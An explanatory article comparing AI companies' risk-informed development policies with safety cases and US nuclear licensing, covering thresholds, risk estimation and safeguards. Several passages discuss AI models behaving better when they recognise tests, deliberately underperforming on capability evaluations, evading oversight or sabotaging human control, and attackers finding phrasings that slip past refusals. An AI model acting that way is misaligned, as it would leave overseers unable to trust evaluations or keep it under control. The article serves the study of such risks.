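# Risk-informed development policies for AI, compared with safety cases and nuclear-style licensing

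## Three ways to decide whether an AI model may go ahead

A risk-informed development policy is a set of published rules that tie an AI company's decisions about training, using and releasing a model to the dangers the company finds in that model. The best-known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote the first versions in 2023 and 2024, when no law required them to, and kept most of the decisions for themselves.

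Proposals for governing AI borrow two practices from other industries that can do great harm. One is licensing, as in the United States, where nobody may build or run a nuclear power plant without a regulator's approval. The other is the safety case, a structured argument for why a system is safe enough to use, which engineers commonly write in nuclear power and aviation.

### Frontier models, and the points at which someone has to decide

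These policies cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) used a similar definition, covering highly capable models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones of the day. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier without changing, because better ones appear. In October 2023 the UK government took the term to cover mainly foundation models, which are huge neural networks built on the transformer design.

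A developer trains such a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so it can be dangerous even before its release. The UK government pointed out that a high-risk system may cause harm if someone leaks or steals it, or if something goes wrong while the developer's own staff are using it.

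The government's document listed five stages at which a developer might need protections: continued training, small-scale use (such as within the company), large-scale release, the addition of new capabilities such as tools or internet access, and irreversible release. In a large-scale release, customers usually send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can still cut off access. Publishing the weights is irreversible because nobody can recall them, and users may be able to strip out the protections. The government advised developers to try small or reversible steps before large or irreversible ones.

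A rule about one stage may not cover the others. Before OpenAI had a policy of the kind described here, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, and the two companies needed the board's approval to deploy any model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. But the board dealt only with deployment, not with whether to train a model of a given size or ability, as OpenAI (2023) explained in its update for that year's AI summit.

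### The policy, the safety case and the licence

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the company policy in its most general form in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. METR used biological weapons as an example. To find out whether a future model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, the developer would run a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specified harmful thing. It would already have set a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary.

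Past that threshold, the developer would need two kinds of safeguards, or measures that lower the risk from a model. The first is a set of refusals, usage limits and monitoring that reliably keeps users from getting such help. Without it, the developer would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. The second is security good enough to stop thieves from taking the weights. If its security fell short, the developer would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

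Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. A risk threshold is a limit that a developer sets on the likelihood and severity of harm, rather than on a model's level of ability, though the early documents often use the words loosely. Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds to what other developers' models already cause. It matters because of an exception that METR suggested. A company might in some scenarios continue development if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, and told its employees, its board and the state that its own work was no longer safe.

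*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. The paper contrasts this with a company's policy, which applies across the organisation rather than to a particular system. A developer typically prepares a safety case before a major decision. Because the definition is tied to a setting, a convincing case for a model that customers reach only through the developer's servers would not show that publishing the same model's weights is safe.

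A licence is permission that an applicant must get from a public authority before going ahead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve a nuclear power plant before anyone builds and operates it, and it oversees the plant throughout its life. The older of the two licensing routes has two steps. The applicant first submits a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and financial information. If the NRC finds "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety", it can grant a construction permit, which allows the applicant to build the plant but not to run it. To run it, the applicant needs an operating licence, which sets limits, including on the reactor's power level.

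### Where the name comes from

Anthropic published the first of the company policies on 19 September 2023. It credited the idea to ARC Evals, the group now called METR, which published its own explanation a week later. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. A chess program was at level 1, and Anthropic placed its own model Claude at level 2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous ability, such as giving bioweapon instructions that are too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine provides. Level 3 was for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show low-level autonomy. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but promised to write that level's safety measures before any of its models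 reached level 3.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to pause if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to protect them. The board approved the policy, and any change also needed its approval, after consultation with the company's Long Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic compared this approach to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. Aircraft makers, however, must also satisfy an aviation authority, and no such authority enforced Anthropic's policy.

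That same September the UK's Technology Secretary asked seven leading AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to publish their policies on nine areas of safety. They did so on 27 October, a few days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The first area was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company assesses risks before developing or deploying a model, sets thresholds in advance, attaches safeguards to each threshold, reassesses the residual risk, and is ready to pause if the safeguards are not in place. The government stressed that all the practices it described were optional.

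The term "risk-informed development policy" comes from OpenAI, which announced a new team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, in October 2023. The team's mission included developing and maintaining a "Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP)", which was to cover tests and monitoring of frontier models, protective actions, and a structure for accountability and oversight. A footnote in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) quotes OpenAI's reason for not calling it a responsible scaling policy: "we can experience dramatic increases in capability without significant increase in scale". Better algorithms could make a model dangerous even if the developer used no more computing power than before.

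This objection to the other policies was weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the UK request, explains in a footnote that "scaling" includes gains from algorithms, and METR used the word just as broadly. Outside the companies, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which favours an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, objected instead to the word "responsible", because it thought no scaling of frontier systems could be responsible at the time. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the finished document, likewise praised OpenAI for avoiding a label that many people thought inaccurate.

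OpenAI also renamed its policy. A later copy of the summit update keeps the same explanatory sentence but replaces "Risk-Informed Development Policy" with "Preparedness Framework". OpenAI (2023) published a beta version under the new name on 18 December. It had four categories of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would score each one low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. In the weapons category, for instance, "medium" meant meaningful help to experts, while "high" included help that would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat.

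OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Madry said, "We really need to have science" (Axios, *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023), but the document acknowledged how little science there was and described its own estimates of the levels as speculative.

Sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary safety commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Only three of them had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit in France and to set thresholds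 at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". By February 2025 the UK government had added further organisations to the list.

These were all first versions. OpenAI, for example, replaced its four levels with two in April 2025, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

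### Five questions to ask of each arrangement

A policy, a safety case and a licence can all call for the same test of the same model, but they differ in who sets the acceptable level of risk, who has to prove what, who judges the proof, who can stop the work, and what happens after a breach.

OpenAI set its own acceptable level of risk in 2023, when it decided that "medium" was low enough for release. The companies that signed in Seoul also set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". A nuclear applicant in the United States, by contrast, has to meet the regulator's standard. Governments did show some interest in a common standard for AI at Seoul, where, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier models.

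The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. A weak or ambiguous test leaves a developer free to continue if it only has to stop when a test shows danger, but holds it back if it must first show that the system is safe. MIRI complained that the early policies put the burden on the wrong side, with growth as the default and vague conditions for stopping. That is a fair description of the default, but not of every clause. Anthropic's policy required increasingly strict demonstrations of safety at higher levels, and the UK government suggested cautious thresholds, so that a developer would act before it reached the level it feared.

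The power to judge the evidence is separate from the power to stop the work, even when the same people hold both. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, its Preparedness team ran the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, and the chief executive or a delegate made the decision. The board could reverse that decision, but the advisory group could not block it. OpenAI also promised audits by independent outsiders, who would check the evaluations but have no say over release. By early 2025, a board committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. All of these people except the auditors answered to OpenAI or sat on its board. MIRI wanted panels of independent actuaries to estimate how risky each company was, so that the public would not have to rely on the company's own assessment.

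The Seoul text names no penalty for breaking the commitments, but a signatory that changes its approach must explain the change to the public. A nuclear operator that fails to meet its commitments risks losing its permission to operate. GAIN's *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions*, a guide from a US programme that supports nuclear developers, explains that the approval depends on a continuing duty to meet the restrictions and commitments in the licence application. METR never expected voluntary commitments to be enough. In October 2023, after readers worried that it might seem to think otherwise, it revised its page to say that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation.

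A government or a company can use more than one of the three arrangements. A developer's policy can require a safety case before a release, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that developers use safety cases to explain how they have followed their policies, including the parts that call for judgement. Law can also incorporate material from voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a compliance framework, a document that a developer publishes to meet a legal duty, here under Californian and European law. It draws on METR's original proposal, but its scope follows the statutes and may differ from that of the company's own policy.

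A licence can depend on a safety case. The standard conditions of a British nuclear site licence require the operator to produce what the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls "an adequate safety case" for any operation that may affect safety, and to have arrangements for reviewing its safety cases periodically. Although the regulator grants the licence, the company that holds it still has primary responsibility for safety under UK law, according to a UK government national report on nuclear safety.

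## What "risk-informed" means, and whether AI risk can be measured

When OpenAI planned its "Risk-Informed Development Policy" in 2023, "risk-informed" already had an official meaning in American nuclear regulation. A risk-informed regulator considers estimates of how likely accidents are alongside older engineering rules, such as safety margins and layers of backup protection, whereas a risk-based regulator would decide on the estimates alone. The NRC's white paper *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) defines both terms. It supports the risk-informed approach but does not endorse the risk-based one.

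AI developers have much less evidence for estimating risk than nuclear regulators do. They can test what a model can do, but estimating the chance that someone gets hurt takes much more than those results.

### Why the NRC does not decide on numbers alone

The white paper defines risk in terms of what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The older nuclear rules, which the NRC calls deterministic, explicitly addressed only the first and last of these. Regulators chose a set of accidents that a plant must be able to withstand, and required safety systems that could prevent them or limit the damage. They considered likelihood implicitly when choosing the accidents. For example, they left out a rupture of the reactor vessel because they thought it too improbable, according to the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*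 (1995).

That policy statement committed the NRC to using probability estimates in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed, while keeping the deterministic rules. One commenter on the draft feared that regulators would use the estimates mainly to remove rules. Another feared that the estimates would add a layer of rules. The NRC left both possibilities open, since an estimate might show that a requirement was needlessly cautious or that a plant needed a new one. But it would not base every decision on the estimates alone. For instance, it would consider them when judging the severity of a violation, but it refused to define severity by them.

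The main reason for this caution is that nobody can calculate the probability of an accident that nobody has thought of. The NRC calls this problem completeness, and gives it as a reason why reactor regulation cannot rely on risk estimates alone. Its remedy is defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that safety never depends entirely on one. A plant should have a design that makes accidents rare, systems that protect the reactor core if one happens, a building that holds in the radioactive material if the core melts anyway, and a site from which people can evacuate. A layer that is unnecessary for every accident in the analysis may still help with one that the analysts missed.

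### A small probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to them. Analysts often use an event tree, which starts with one mishap and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. Two diesel generators should then take over, but both fail one time in 100. If they do, a steam-driven pump can cool the reactor core, but it fails one time in 10. If the pump fails too, the crew may still restore power before the core overheats, but they fail one time in four. The last barrier is the containment building around the reactor, which fails one time in 20.

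| What happens after the outside supply fails | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.04 × 0.99 | 0.0396 |
| The generators fail, but the pump works | 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00036 |
| The pump fails too, but the crew restores power in time | 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.75 | 0.00003 |
| The crew is too late and the core overheats, but the building holds | 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.95 | 0.0000095 |
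| The building fails early as well | 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.05 | 0.0000005 |

The last two rows add up to a core damage frequency of 0.00001 a year, or one in 100,000. Only the bottom row counts towards the large early release frequency, which covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. Analysts do the same for pipe breaks, fires, floods and earthquakes, then add the results to get totals for the whole plant.

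The hardest probabilities to estimate are often those of several things failing together. If each generator failed independently once in 20 attempts, both would fail once in 400. The tree above uses one in 100 because contaminated fuel or a flooded room could disable both generators at once. An analyst who overlooked these shared causes would underestimate the chance of losing both generators by a factor of four.

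The NRC's first such assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, was also the first systematic attempt to estimate the probability of reactor accidents. In 1978 an NRC-appointed review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, both major investigations still recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, as the NRC recounted in 1995.

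### How much nuclear risk is acceptable

A risk estimate is not much help until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. The NRC did this for nuclear plants in 1986, when it adopted safety goals. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from other accidents that Americans generally face. For the population of the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If other accidents killed five people in 10,000 every year, the reactor could add at most five deaths per 10 million people each year under the first goal.

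The goals were not a regulation, and estimating how many people would die from damage to a reactor takes a long calculation. In practice, regulators mostly use two stand-ins. Core damage frequency stands in for the risk of fatal cancer, with a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Large early release frequency stands in for the risk of early death, with a benchmark of one in 100,000. Both benchmarks were already in the NRC's draft guidance (1997) for operators who want to make changes to their plants.

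The current version is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), or Regulatory Guide 1.174. It deals with changes that need the regulator's approval, and sorts them by how much they would raise each frequency:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | How the regulator treats the request |
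|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers it, usually without needing the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below the benchmark |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The operator of the plant in the event tree might want to keep a generator out of service for longer during maintenance, while the reactor is running. That generator would be unavailable more often, raising the chance that neither generator can supply power from 1% to 1.3%. Core damage from a loss of outside electricity would become 30% more frequent, an increase of three in a million per year. This increase falls in the middle row, so the operator would have to show that total core damage frequency is below one in 10,000 per year. If the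 total for all the plant's accident sequences was six in 100,000 per year before the change, it would rise to 6.3 in 100,000, which is low enough. Large early releases would increase by 1.5 in 10 million per year, also in the middle row, and the operator would have to pass the corresponding test for those.

A purely risk-based regulator could approve the request at this point. The NRC also considers whether the change complies with existing regulations, preserves defence in depth and leaves adequate safety margins, and how the operator will monitor its effects. The operator might offer daily staff checks of the remaining generator. But under the guide, engineered systems are preferable to procedures, so a temporary power supply might be more convincing. The regulator should also keep track of earlier changes, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If the chance of losing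 both generators rose to 2.5% instead, core damage frequency would go up by 15 in a million, and the NRC would normally reject the request.

These boundaries are approximate. Under the guide, analysts should consider uncertainty in their inputs and models, and in what they may have left out. A result just below a limit calls for closer review and does not pass automatically.

Risk figures may soon play a larger role in nuclear regulation. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed a large set of reforms that it described as more flexible and risk-informed. One of them concerns the rule that covers plant changes operators may make without prior approval. It would let operators use risk figures to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting in August, gives December 2026 as the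 expected date of the final version.

Aviation has a numerical target too. For large passenger aircraft, American and European authorities want any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The gap between this target and the nuclear benchmark is smaller than it looks, because the units differ. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would have a three-in-a-million chance per year of one such failure, and it has many other parts that could fail catastrophically. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer could check the target by flying an aircraft and counting failures. Engineers have to calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts, much as nuclear analysts do.

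### What a capability threshold leaves out

AI policies mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's 2023 "high" level for weapons, for instance, depended on whether a model could help anyone with basic training. A risk threshold would also have to account for how many people would try to use that ability, how many of them would get past the model's refusals, how many would then succeed in a laboratory, and how many others would die as a result. For example, a policy might require that the chance of an attack killing more than 1,000 people because of the model stay below one in 10,000 a year.

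Two models with the same score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can therefore pose very different risks if one stays on the developer's servers and the other's weights are public. The risk also depends on conditions outside the company. If hospitals improve their defences against hackers, the same model becomes less dangerous to them.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make this point in general terms in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that abilities are sources of risk, and that capability test scores are inputs to a risk model, which should then estimate likelihood and harm. They found that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stopped at measuring abilities. Test scores are imperfect even as measures of ability, because a single benchmark may reflect several abilities.

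By the NRC's definitions, the early AI policies were closer to deterministic than to risk-informed. The developer picked some very bad events, such as a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon, and required protection against them. Its view of how likely they were was implicit in its choice of threshold, just as nuclear regulators' view was implicit in their decision to leave out vessel rupture. A deterministic approach can be defensible, and nuclear regulators relied mainly on one for decades. But they could draw on operating experience, testing programmes and known engineering margins. An engineering margin is much harder to define for a chatbot's refusal to discuss pathogens.

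### How much a clean test record can prove

A developer might hope to get a probability directly, by running many tests and counting the failures. Suppose that testers send a model *n* dangerous requests, that it refuses every one, and that its true rate of failure is *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

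(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which is why this is called the "rule of three". A hundred refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%. To claim a rate below one in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total.

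Even a rate of one in 10,000 may not be low. If people sent a million dangerous requests a year, the model would answer about 100 of them. If they sent only 50, it would answer one every 200 years on average. The test result is the same in both cases, but the risk to the public also depends on how many dangerous requests people send, which the test did not measure.

Developers can afford to run 30,000 trials on software, but the formula also requires that the trials be independent and resemble the situations in which the model will be used. Neither is easy to arrange. Testers often write one request and vary the wording. If 30,000 requests are variations on 100 ideas, and the model handles all the variations on an idea in the same way, the developer has only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.01% back to 3%.

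Adversaries make this worse because they do not choose their requests at random. Suppose one strange phrase in a billion gets past a model's refusals every time. A random sample of 30,000 phrases will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can keep searching, learn from each refusal, and share the phrase once he has found it. The failure rate for people who use the phrase is then 100%, even though the test correctly measured a very low average failure rate.

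A model that could recognise tests would cause a different problem. An inspector's presence does not change how reliably a diesel generator starts, but if an AI model behaved better whenever a situation looked like a test, a perfect record would only be evidence of how it behaves in such situations. Running a hundred times as many tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but no more relevant to how the model behaves in other situations. The model could also perform below its real level in a dangerous-capability evaluation, leading the developer to conclude that it needed no further protection. Touzet and colleagues doubt more generally that watching models in a laboratory can make anyone certain of how they will behave elsewhere. The developer also has no blueprint of a trained model from which to predict its behaviour.

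Developers can still learn a lot from tests. A single failure may be enough to show that a safeguard does not work, and deliberate attacks by skilled testers are far more informative than random requests. But if a team does not get past the safeguard in, say, two weeks, no simple formula converts that result into an annual probability.

### Whether to put a number on AI risk

Risk managers in other industries usually start by stating how much risk they will tolerate. They then list what could go wrong, estimate the likelihood and severity of each item, and add protections until the risk is low enough. On this view, the early scaling policies skipped the first step. They set a level of AI ability at which a developer must add protections, without specifying how much risk would remain below that level or after the protections were added.

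The omission makes it hard to tell whether a threshold is in the right place. For example, whether to draw the line at a model that helps anyone with basic training, or at one that helps a tenth of such people, depends on how many attacks each would lead to and how many would be tolerable. Words such as "unlikely" have a similar weakness. A developer that calls a disaster unlikely might mean one chance in 10 or one in 1,000. If the disaster then happens, the developer can always claim bad luck because it gave no number. That explanation would be plausible if it had estimated one in 10, but an estimate of one in 1,000 would probably have been a mistake.

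Touzet and colleagues, including Siméon Campos of SaferAI, propose a way to fill the gap. They define AI risk modelling as describing the steps that lead from a source of danger to actual harm, then estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. Under one arrangement they outline, regulators would require developers to build such models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits fixed beforehand. Touzet and colleagues leave the limits to policymakers, because modelling cannot determine how much risk people ought to accept.

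An obvious objection is that many of the numbers would be guesses, and that precise figures would make them look more scientific than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 criminal groups a year try to use a model to attack hospitals, that the model gives one in 10 of them decisive help, that one in 10 of those succeeds, and that a successful attack does $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a reasonable range for the result is about $1 million to $90 million. If all four errors push the result in the same direction, it could be as low as about $120,000 or as high as $810 million.

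The errors might well all be in the same direction. A model that is more capable than expected would help more groups, make their attacks more successful, and perhaps attract more criminals. Touzet and colleagues found that published work on AI risk tends to neglect such connections between probabilities. Its scenarios usually covered a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and rarely followed the whole path from the model to the harm. If the tolerable damage were $50 million a year, a regulator could not use the hospital estimate to decide whether to approve the model. A developer that wanted approval could also adjust one or two of its guesses until the estimate fell below the limit, and it would be difficult to prove that the developer had done anything wrong.

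Part of this objection has a good answer. Someone who declares a model safe without giving numbers has made the same guesses without writing them down. The NRC argued in 1995 that the uncertainties in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) come from limits to knowledge "that are not created by PRA, but are often exposed by it". Nuclear analysts also lacked a long record of reactor accidents, so they had to build up their estimates from smaller events, as AI analysts would.

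But the smaller events in a nuclear plant are things like pumps failing to start, for which there are records, and reactor physics is well understood. An AI analyst has to estimate what criminals will attempt with abilities that did not exist a year ago. For now, AI risk models are more convincing as a way to find which assumptions matter most and where better evidence would change a decision. In the hospital example, measuring how much the model helps attackers could be useful to the developer, while a more careful estimate of average damage might hardly affect what the developer does. Using the final figure as a pass mark would be the risk-based approach that the NRC rejects for reactors, and the data would be much weaker.

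A developer could also use a semi-quantitative method, which puts events into broad bands of likelihood and severity. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which uses such bands to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. A band from one in 1,000 to one in 100 is less precise than a single figure, but it is easier to defend and still more specific than the word "unlikely".

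The other half of being risk-informed is setting firm requirements that rule out certain events or designs, which can be done without good probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found such requirements alongside risk estimates in all five industries they examined (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations). For AI, they want more research into systems whose safety developers can verify mathematically, because today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees of that kind.

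Defence in depth is easier to copy, since a developer can combine refusals, monitoring and limits on access. But layers add less protection when the same thing can defeat several of them. If refusals miss one dangerous request in 10, and monitoring misses one in 10 of those, one in 100 gets through. If the same disguised wording gets past both, one in 10 gets through. Someone who steals the weights bypasses all three layers.

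## How a risk-informed development policy works

A developer with a risk-informed development policy identifies the ways its models could cause severe harm, sets thresholds, tests its models against them, and matches safeguards to the results. It then decides whether to go ahead, reports what it found, and revises the policy. The developer's own staff do most of this work, including judging the results.

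OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all follow these steps, but their rules are quite different. The main texts are version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

### Naming the harms

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It closely tracks an AI ability if the ability could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, nobody could have done the same damage with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The company's Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how each harm could occur.

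Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research meet these criteria. Persuasion, one of OpenAI's four categories in 2023, is no longer on the list. Nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's tendency to underperform on tests or undermine its safeguards, are on a secondary list for further research. OpenAI has good reason to insist on measurement, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But some serious dangers are hard to measure, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers.

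Google DeepMind's policy covers weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research, and models that undermine human control. Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model could reach OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds.

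### Setting the thresholds

OpenAI has two levels for each kind of ability. High means a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical means it could create a new kind of danger.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to people with basic training who want to create a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish with laboratory tools and no human help |
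| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

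A model that reaches the High level for weapons or cybersecurity needs strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions, before its staff use a High model on a large scale. For self-improvement, the High level requires only security.

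At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. It had not worked out what those safeguards should be when it wrote version 2, so its instruction in all three categories was to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

All three companies judge how much dangerous help a model gives by comparing it with a world without today's AI. OpenAI's baseline for its High level in biology is the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is the best models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, small increases in danger add up toward the threshold. If developers instead compared their models with their rivals' latest ones, each could accurately report adding almost no danger even as the total grew.

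Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a catastrophic weapon. It crosses the threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to make a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

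The threshold for sabotage also depends on how people use the model. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI system and give it wide access to sensitive assets, and the system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model can cross this threshold without further training if staff come to trust it with more of their work.

Anthropic considers the automated research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, developers normally increase computing power threefold in a year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

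OpenAI's Critical level requires either progress five times as fast as in 2024 or a superhuman research agent. A company whose rate of progress tripled because of automation would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold is not crossed if AI does much of the work while overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons, and acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to define precisely.

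Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. Its cyber level, for instance, applies to a model that helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition refers to expected harm, as a risk threshold would, but gives neither a probability nor a number of victims. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

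### Testing the model

A test result applies to one version of a model, and the next version may be more capable. Google DeepMind therefore sets alert thresholds, which should warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It does a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, and repeats it for a later version only if that version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. The testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that outsiders might add later.

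It is hard to know how early such a warning should come. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin of scale between a model and the danger point. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed the tests in one field to establish this margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict such a margin. It then replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was more flexible and also required Anthropic to justify a finding that a model was not dangerous.

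In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. It said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was increasingly difficult, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. OpenAI has a rule for models that seem to be underperforming deliberately. It will either look for a way to draw out the model's real ability or assume a cautious upper estimate.

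### Matching safeguards to the results

A threshold protects people only if the safeguards attached to it work. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. The commentary on version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI had not committed itself to much because it did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

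Anthropic separates the protections it plans to provide from those it recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons, the two are similar. Anthropic promises to at least maintain its existing protections, which include programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, and it expects these to meet its industry recommendation.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises to do itself is much larger for new weapons. It recommends safeguards that even a well-funded team could not reliably defeat, and security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. It promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to give policymakers ideas for detecting such threats early. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would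 set the pace. Its original commitment to pause, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, did not depend on what its rivals did.

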